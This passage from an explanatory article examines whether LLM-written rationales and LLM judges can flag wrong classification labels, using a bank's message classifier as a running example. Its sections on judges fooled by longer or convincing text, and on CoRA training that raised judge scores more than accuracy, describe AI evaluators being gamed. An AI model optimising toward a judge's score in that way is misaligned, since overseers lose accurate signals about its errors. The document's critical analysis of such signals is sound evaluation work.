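On average, models recognised bad reasoning more often when the answer was also wrong, and they were no better than chance at recognising an explanation that left out a necessary step. Individual models differed widely. When the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong, GPT-4o confirmed the flaw every time, while GPT-5 did so slightly less than half the time.

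The researchers checked whether the models had followed instructions, using an automated verifier and some manual review, and report that malformed outputs were rare. A few of the judge's misses may still be cases where the model failed to write the intended flaw. But the judge's prompt named the flaw and asked only for a yes or no, and a judge that has to find a flaw by itself would probably miss more.

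A judge's agreement with its own writing is also a poor guide to its reliability. Models with higher self-agreement reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that physicians had validated. Within a single model, self-agreement on a medical concept did not predict how often the model made mistakes about it.

A judge can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs compare a correct answer with one that contained a planted error, pick the better answer and explain their choice. Another LLM checked 100 explanations of correct verdicts from each judge and found that 78 of the 700 did not identify the planted error. A human annotator agreed on 68 of those 78, which is about 10% of the 700 verdicts. The annotator could see the checking LLM's decisions, which may have inflated the agreement.

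Wang's distinction between predicting a choice and explaining it applies to these judges too. With two answers to choose from, a judge can pick the better one by guessing, or because it mistook a harmless difference for the error. Anyone who tests judges only on their verdicts will count these cases as successes.

Longer text misled some judges. In one test, the researchers doubled the length of the flawed answer in each pair without removing its error. They used pairs that at least one judge had already got wrong, and counted a success only if the judge chose correctly both before and after the change. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on 32.2% of the pairs, compared with 73.9% when only the style was polished. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 84.7% in both tests.

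On a separate set of 139 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall (76.3%), but it chose correctly on only 36.7% of the 30 pairs where the flawed answer lacked an essential condition. The judges were comparing answers rather than scoring rationales, though a rationale that leaves out the one neighbour labelled "fraud" has the same kind of fault.

### How judges' mistakes weaken a quality score

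Suppose the bank's model gives 900 right labels and 100 wrong ones, and its rationale is flawed for 90 of the right labels (10%) and 60 of the wrong ones (60%). A judge that flagged every flawed rationale and no others would flag wrong labels at six times the rate of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 6.

Suppose the judge flags 80% of flawed rationales and 20% of sound ones, which is close to the averages for self-written text. It then flags 48 flawed and 8 sound rationales among the wrong labels (56%), and 72 flawed and 162 sound ones among the right labels (26%). The likelihood ratio drops to about 2.2, even though the rationales are as informative as before. A weak link between an LLM judge's scores and correctness may therefore be partly due to the judge's errors.

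This example assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often for right and wrong labels. If convincing rationales for wrong labels fool it more often, as DeepSeek-V3's justifications fooled the raters, the ratio falls further. A judge may also recognise a wrong label and mark down its rationale for that reason alone, as happened in the physics experiments, which instead makes the link look stronger than it is.

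The bank could find out which is happening by having people mark the flaws in a sample of rationales and checking whether the judge identifies the same flaws, not just whether it gives the same score.

### Letting readers check the evidence

The bank can still show its rationales, because when one cites evidence, staff can check it. When the model writes that "all five similar messages were billing", an employee who opens the messages will find two labelled "fraud". In the case of the customer with the strange charge, an employee who opens the fifth message will see that it came from another customer who didn't recognise a shop.

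Presentation may also matter more to people than it did to the LLM raters. Zhu and colleagues cite two studies of how it affects people. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), easier explanations made people less likely to accept wrong predictions. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a more readable format helped people find errors. An LLM doesn't get bored or skip a long paragraph, so numbered steps could help a busy employee even though they made no difference to the LLM raters.

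The benefit depends on staff opening the sources and comparing them with the claims. The URIEL+ annotators had access to the sources but still missed the false claim in the rationale for Garo.

Omissions are harder to catch because a reader who follows only the citations doesn't see the uncited neighbours. The bank could show all five neighbours with their labels next to the rationale and mark the uncited ones.

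Even then, staff would see only what the search returned. They would find similar messages that the search had missed only if they doubted the label enough to search again.

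## Using rationale scores to filter, calibrate and train

The bank in the example handles too many messages for staff to read the retrieved neighbours behind every label, so it may want a program to act on a score for each rationale. The program could drop low-scoring cases, adjust the model's stated confidence, or use the scores in training. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on tasks without retrieval, but have rarely checked whether correct labels get higher scores.

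### Filtering a patent classifier's training data

In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025) trained small models to sort about two million US patents into 637 technical classes. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen3-30B, labels each patent and writes a rationale of under 60 words. The rationales only determine how much each example counts in training the smaller "student" models, through a trust score that averages three measures. The students don't learn to write rationales.

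Self-consistency compares three rationales that the teacher writes for the same patent. With *f* again turning a text into a vector, and *k* = 3, it is the average similarity of the pairs:

SC = 2/(*k*(*k* − 1)) × Σ over pairs *i* < *j* of cos(*f*(*r*ᵢ), *f*(*r*ⱼ)).

Class entailment alignment is the cosine similarity between the rationale and a one-sentence definition of the predicted class, averaged if the teacher predicts several classes. Despite its name, it doesn't use an entailment model. For the last measure, another LLM reads the patent, the predicted classes and the rationale, and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then converts the rating *s* to a number between 0 and 1. If applied as written, this formula gives the judge little influence, because it converts a rating of 1 ("completely illogical") to 0.73 and a rating of 5 to 0.99.

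Training minimises

Σ 1{trust(*x*) ≥ τ} × trust(*x*) × loss(*x*),

where the loss measures how wrong the student is on patent *x*. Examples below the threshold τ drop out, and the rest count in proportion to their trust.

Self-consistency and the judge would probably not have detected the bank's mistake over the strange charge, because the model would give roughly the same accurate count of neighbours each time.

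Three annotators with experience of patent examination rated 1,000 rationales for logic, plausibility and fit with the predicted class, and the trust score correlated with their ratings at 0.685. The sample covered low, medium and high trust scores evenly, which tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample would. The researchers don't report whether the teacher was right more often at high trust, though they could have checked this because the dataset includes each patent's official classes.

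The published correlations also can't all be right if the scores are simple averages. Self-consistency alone had a correlation of 0.623 with the ratings and class alignment alone had 0.612, but the two together had only 0.584. For two scores with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂, the correlation of their sum with the ratings is

(*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂) / (standard deviation of the sum).

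The denominator is never larger than *s*₁ + *s*₂, so when both correlations are positive, the result can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers combined the scores in another way.

This table shows how filtering affected the smallest student, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so common classes affect it more than they affect macro-F1.

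| Training data | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | All classes of a patent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.821 | 0.401 | 64.8% |
| Trust above 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.439 | 67.7% |
| Trust above 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.462 | 79.3% |
| Trust above 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.404 | 93.0% |

The strictest filter raised micro-F1 by 14 points but barely changed macro-F1, probably because it removed too many examples of rare classes. The paper's headline gain of 38.7% in macro-F1 comes from comparing a student with 3 billion parameters (0.556) with baselines that used the small student (0.401).

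Training a student on all the rationales, good and bad, is simpler than filtering them and gave a micro-F1 of 0.942. Careful selection raised that by about two points, but selecting rationales by an LLM judge alone (0.893) or by self-consistency alone (0.932) was worse than keeping them all.

The results show that the trust score selected useful training examples, but they don't show that the filter removed wrong labels or that a patent office could use the score to choose which labels to check. Yoo and colleagues describe the student's target as the teacher's labels in one place and the true labels in another. If the student learned from the true labels, there were no wrong ones to remove. The paper also doesn't report how many patents each threshold removed, or what happened when the same number were removed at random.

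### Quoting evidence to calibrate confidence

The confidence that LLMs state has often been too high. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that most stated values fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that stated confidence predicted errors poorly. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that having models reason step by step first did not improve the calibration of their stated confidence.

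Quotations might help where free reasoning does not, since a model has to find them in the text. In *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) tested this by having four LLMs classify tweets about disasters and quote the words that supported their labels. In one version, the model produced the quotation and the label together, while in the other, a separate second stage used the quotation to set the confidence. Confidence estimates could improve whether the quotation came before or after the label. Confidence fell significantly when irrelevant quotations replaced valid ones.

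That fall shows that the models paid attention to the quotations. Whether it helps anyone find wrong labels is a separate matter, since good calibration doesn't require a high AUROC. A common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

ECE = Σₘ (share of predictions in group *m*) × |accuracy in *m* − average confidence in *m*|.

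Suppose the bank's model labels 1,000 messages, 800 of them correctly, and gives 95% confidence every time. Its ECE is 15 points and its AUROC is 0.5. The table shows two ways asking for quotations might change these scores.

| Effect of quoting | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls to 80% on every message | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Confidence falls to 60% on 150 of the 200 wrong labels only | 9.8 points | 0.88 |

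The first change makes calibration perfect but doesn't help staff decide which labels to check. The second helps them find three quarters of the errors, although the model remains poorly calibrated.

The disaster-tweet method can have the second effect only if models quote irrelevant text mainly when their labels are wrong. Elbakian and Carton give some reason to expect this, since they found that GPT-4 quoted less of the right evidence when it was wrong. But lowering confidence when quotations are irrelevant would miss errors in which the model quotes the right passage and misreads it. It would also lower confidence in right labels with badly chosen quotations. A fair test would compare the AUROC of the confidence with and without quotations for the same labels.

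Training a model to report its confidence can make it easier to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. After such training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model reported low confidence for most of its errors. Its confidence in right answers also fell, so the benefit depends on how much more it fell for wrong ones.

### Rewarding well-supported answers

If good rationales and right answers should go together, one could train a model to produce both. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, did this for multiple-choice questions in mathematics, medicine and elementary science. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward for a response is

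*R* = *A*(1 + λ*T*) − γ(1 − *A*)*C* − β max(*C* − *Q*, 0).

*A* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *C* is the probability the model gives its chosen option after writing the rationale. *Q* is an LLM judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the rationale supports that option. The judge doesn't see the gold answer. *T* rises with *C* and *Q* and falls with the gap between them. The Greek letters are weights.

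For a wrong answer, the reward reduces to −γ*C* − β max(*C* − *Q*, 0). If the model is 90% confident and the judge scores the rationale 0.3, the reward is −0.9γ − 0.6β. If the judge scores it 0.9, the reward is −0.9γ. So when two wrong answers are equally confident, the one with the more convincing rationale gets the higher reward, although the model can also reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence.

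The results for Gemma 2 9B on medical questions suggest that this matters.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Average rationale support (*Q*) | 81.5% | 94.5% |
| Average gap between *C* and *Q* | 18.3 points | 6.0 points |
| ECE | 46.9 points | 42.2 points |

The gap between confidence and support shrank by two thirds, as intended, but mostly because the judge gave the rationales higher scores. The model's average confidence probably stayed at about 98%, while 44% of its answers were still wrong.

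These averages also limit how useful *Q* could be for finding errors. Even if every right answer had a perfect rationale score, the wrong ones must have averaged at least

(0.945 − 0.556) / 0.444 = 0.88.

The same calculation for the untrained model gives 0.62. Training therefore left much less room for the score to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although the paper doesn't report how well the score distinguished them before or after training.

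This was the largest rise in rationale scores among the nine combinations of model and dataset. Rewarding the rationale had no clear effect on accuracy or ECE. The full reward produced higher accuracy than a reward for right answers alone in five combinations and lower accuracy in four, with an average gain of about 0.2 points. ECE was lower in five combinations and higher in four.

After training, the wording of the rationales became slightly more informative about correctness in most cases. Xiong and colleagues trained a simple classifier, much like the classroom error detector, to predict correctness from features of the language. Its AUROC was higher on the trained model's rationales than on the untrained model's in seven of the nine combinations. For Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics it rose from 0.665 to 0.741, but on medicine and science the AUROCs for the trained models were between 0.50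 and 0.63.

### When training on rationales helps or harms

A model can also learn from finished rationales without a judge. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* compared, on 18 tasks, training on labels alone with training on a rationale followed by the label. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Training on rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

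Calibration did better, improving on 12 tasks compared with training on labels alone. The two effects were closely related. If ΔAcc is the gain in accuracy and ΔECE is the reduction in calibration error, the fitted line is

ΔECE = 0.75 × ΔAcc + 0.046.

On this line, calibration still improves when accuracy falls by up to about six points. A bank that checked only calibration could therefore miss that its model makes more mistakes.

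The researchers attribute both effects to task difficulty, which they measured partly by the accuracy of the model trained only on labels. Their printed formula for this has an apparent sign error, because it would predict a gain of at least 67 points on every task. With the sign that matches their plot, it is

ΔAcc = 0.67 − 0.80 × (accuracy with labels only),

which predicts a gain below about 84% accuracy and a loss above it. The exact figure comes from one small model, LLaMA-2-7B, but the direction makes sense. Easy classification leaves little to reason about, and the model can talk itself out of a right answer.

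An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced each rationale with meaningless tokens of equal length, accuracy returned to about the level of training on labels alone, so the content of the rationales caused the harm. In a sample of 100 errors, 57 rationales were illogical and 23 merely repeated the problem. The answer contradicted the rationale in only two cases, so a check for label consistency would have missed nearly all the errors.

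### Highly rated rationales, worse predictions

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, found similar harm from rationales that a clinical expert rated highly, so poor rationales may not fully explain such results. Their models used a person's health history to predict whether they would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. GPT-5.4 wrote the training rationales after being told the outcome. The expert's average scores for logic, medical accuracy, relevance and fidelity to the record were between 7.00 and 8.67, apparently out of ten. These averages are all multiples of one sixth, so the expert may have rated only about six rationales for each sex.

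Models trained on labels alone had a mean AUC of 0.734 across 504 combinations of settings, compared with 0.604 for models trained to write a free-form rationale first. More training data helped the label-only models more. In a test on 853 people, the best rationale model wrongly predicted dementia for 86 people and missed 112 cases, while the best label-only model wrongly predicted it for 26 and missed 98. Many of the false alarms came from treating common risks, such as smoking or high body weight, as sufficient evidence.

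The order of the output mattered a great deal. This table shows the AUC for a separate comparison in which both versions with rationales used the same text.

| Model | Label only | Rationale, then label | Label, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

GPT-5.4 knew the right label when it wrote the training rationales, so they reflect that label. A model trained to write the rationale first can learn to infer the label from the rationale. For a new patient, the model has to write its own rationale without knowing the outcome, and it then bases its label on what it wrote. Putting the label first avoids this dependence.

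The same kind of rationale helped when it was included in a prompt. Untrained models had a mean AUC of 0.648 when given five worked examples with rationales, up from 0.563 when asked for reasoning without examples. The flood-damage classifier also uses rationales in its prompt, so the training result does not imply that its approach is harmful.

The expert judged whether each rationale soundly explained an outcome that was already known. Smoking can be a sound reason to expect dementia even if it is also common among people who never develop it. To predict well, a model has to learn what distinguishes people who develop dementia from those who don't, and the expert's ratings did not measure that. Similarly, training the bank's classifier on well-written rationales for past messages would not necessarily improve it.

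### Other signals in the same system

A bank that wants to know which labels to check has several signals besides rationale scores, some of them almost free.

| Signal | When it is available | How it can miss a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement and distance | Neighbours' labels and distances are known before the model runs | Close neighbours can share the wrong label |
| Predictors of retrieval usefulness | Mostly before the model runs | A relevant passage can omit the deciding fact |
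| Stated confidence | With the label | The model may state high confidence for everything |
| Agreement across samples | After several runs | The model can repeat the same mistake |
| Rationale score | After the rationale, often with a second model | True evidence can support the wrong label |

Neighbour agreement here means the share of neighbours whose label matches the model's. For Garo, a program that counted neighbours would have flagged the wrong label that all five annotators failed to flag. It would also have flagged cases where the model was right to disagree with the neighbours' vote, and it would probably have missed the wrong label for the strange charge.

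Stated confidence has the best direct evidence in its favour, since low confidence was a much stronger warning of error than a flawed rationale in the URIEL+ study. Agreement across samples can be misleading. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* measured confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. On five difficult tasks, models trained only on labels had an average ECE of 0.506 on this measure, which probably means that their sampled answers often agreed when they were wrong. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a study of extracting information from reports on cyber threats, treats consistent output, useful ranking and calibration as separate quantities.

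Predictors of retrieval usefulness estimate how much the retrieved material will help. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested them on 3,610 questions that Llama-3-8B answered from Wikipedia passages. They define usefulness as

*U* = answer quality with the passages − answer quality without them.

Retrieval can make a model's answer worse. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in basketball, one model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without a retrieved passage. It no longer gave the right answer when it was given a passage on the right topic that mentioned the record of six awards but not the player's name.

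Some of the predictors use the search scores or the similarity of the retrieved passages, and others use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. Combined predictors had a correlation of at most about 0.26 with usefulness and 0.40 with answer quality. These correlations are modest, but the search-based predictors need no rationale or judge. The best single predictor varied with the search method, and one predictor that worked weakly with two methods correlated in the wrong direction with the third. As the number of passages grew, predictors based on the passages became less accurate, while answer perplexity became a more accurate predictor.

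No study cited here compares all five signals on the same classifications, and correlations from different tasks do not show which signal is best, so the bank would have to compare them on its own messages.

### Validating a score before using it

The bank should start with a random sample of recent messages that played no part in building the system. Staff label them without seeing the model's label or rationale, since a convincing rationale might sway them. The system then labels the same messages and records every signal. The number of errors matters more than the number of messages. Detecting a warning sign as weak as the flaw flag in the URIEL+ study takes about 75 wrong labels, or roughly 580 messages if 13% of labels are wrong.

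For each signal, the bank ranks the messages from most to least trustworthy and accepts those whose score *s* is at least *t*. It then calculates

share accepted = (number with *s* ≥ *t*) / (all messages)

accuracy = (number right with *s* ≥ *t*) / (number with *s* ≥ *t*)

and plots one against the other as *t* changes. A useless signal gives a flat line at the overall accuracy. The invented results below are for a system that is right 87% of the time.

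| Signal | Accuracy with 90% accepted | With 70% accepted | With 50% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Rationale score | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Neighbour agreement | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Both combined | 92% | 95% | 97% |

A score can easily beat random selection without being worth paying for. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2025) found that using a model's confidence to choose disaster tweets for people to check was better than choosing them at random. The rationale score in this table would also beat random selection, but it would be a waste of money because neighbour agreement already identifies the same errors.

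To test for this, the bank can again compare two error detectors, this time with and without the rationale score. It fits both on half of the sample, and the fuller one is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × agreement + *b*₂ × distance + *b*₃ × confidence + *b*₄ × rationale score,

where *p* is the probability that the label is right. The comparison that counts is on the other half, where the bank checks how many errors each detector finds if staff review the same number of messages. Tian and colleagues added predictors one group at a time in a similar way. With one search method, adding measures of readability to the search predictors and the perplexity of the passages changed the correlation with answer quality from 0.309 to 0.308. Adding the perplexity of the answer to the search predictors alone raised it from 0.295 to 0.392. Both readability and answer perplexity sound relevant, but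 only the second was worth having.

The bank should also choose its threshold on one half of its labelled examples and measure accuracy on the other half. It should be careful with perfect scores, because even if all *n* accepted labels are right, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. In the URIEL+ study, all 73 of Llama's high-confidence labels were correct, which is still compatible with an error rate of about 4%.

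All of these results need to be broken down by class. If 5% of messages concern fraud, a threshold could withhold all of them and still accept 95% of the total with excellent accuracy. Similarly, the strictest patent filter improved results on the common classes, but the average over classes fell. When a label rests on the absence of something, there may be no positive evidence to cite, as with the depression labels, where the sufficiency gate would have rejected most of the correct ones.

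The rationale score needs to be validated again whenever the model, prompt, search method or set of labels changes. After training, Gemma's average rationale score rose by 13 points but its accuracy rose by only 4, so many more labels would have passed a threshold set before training, without a matching gain in accuracy. This risk is greatest when the score is part of the training, because training then rewards anything that raises the score, including changes that don't make the labels more accurate.

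Between validations, staff normally see only the withheld messages, so errors among the accepted ones go unnoticed. The bank can look for these errors by sending staff a small random share of accepted messages, without the model's label or rationale, and checking whether the error rate still matches the rate expected from validation.
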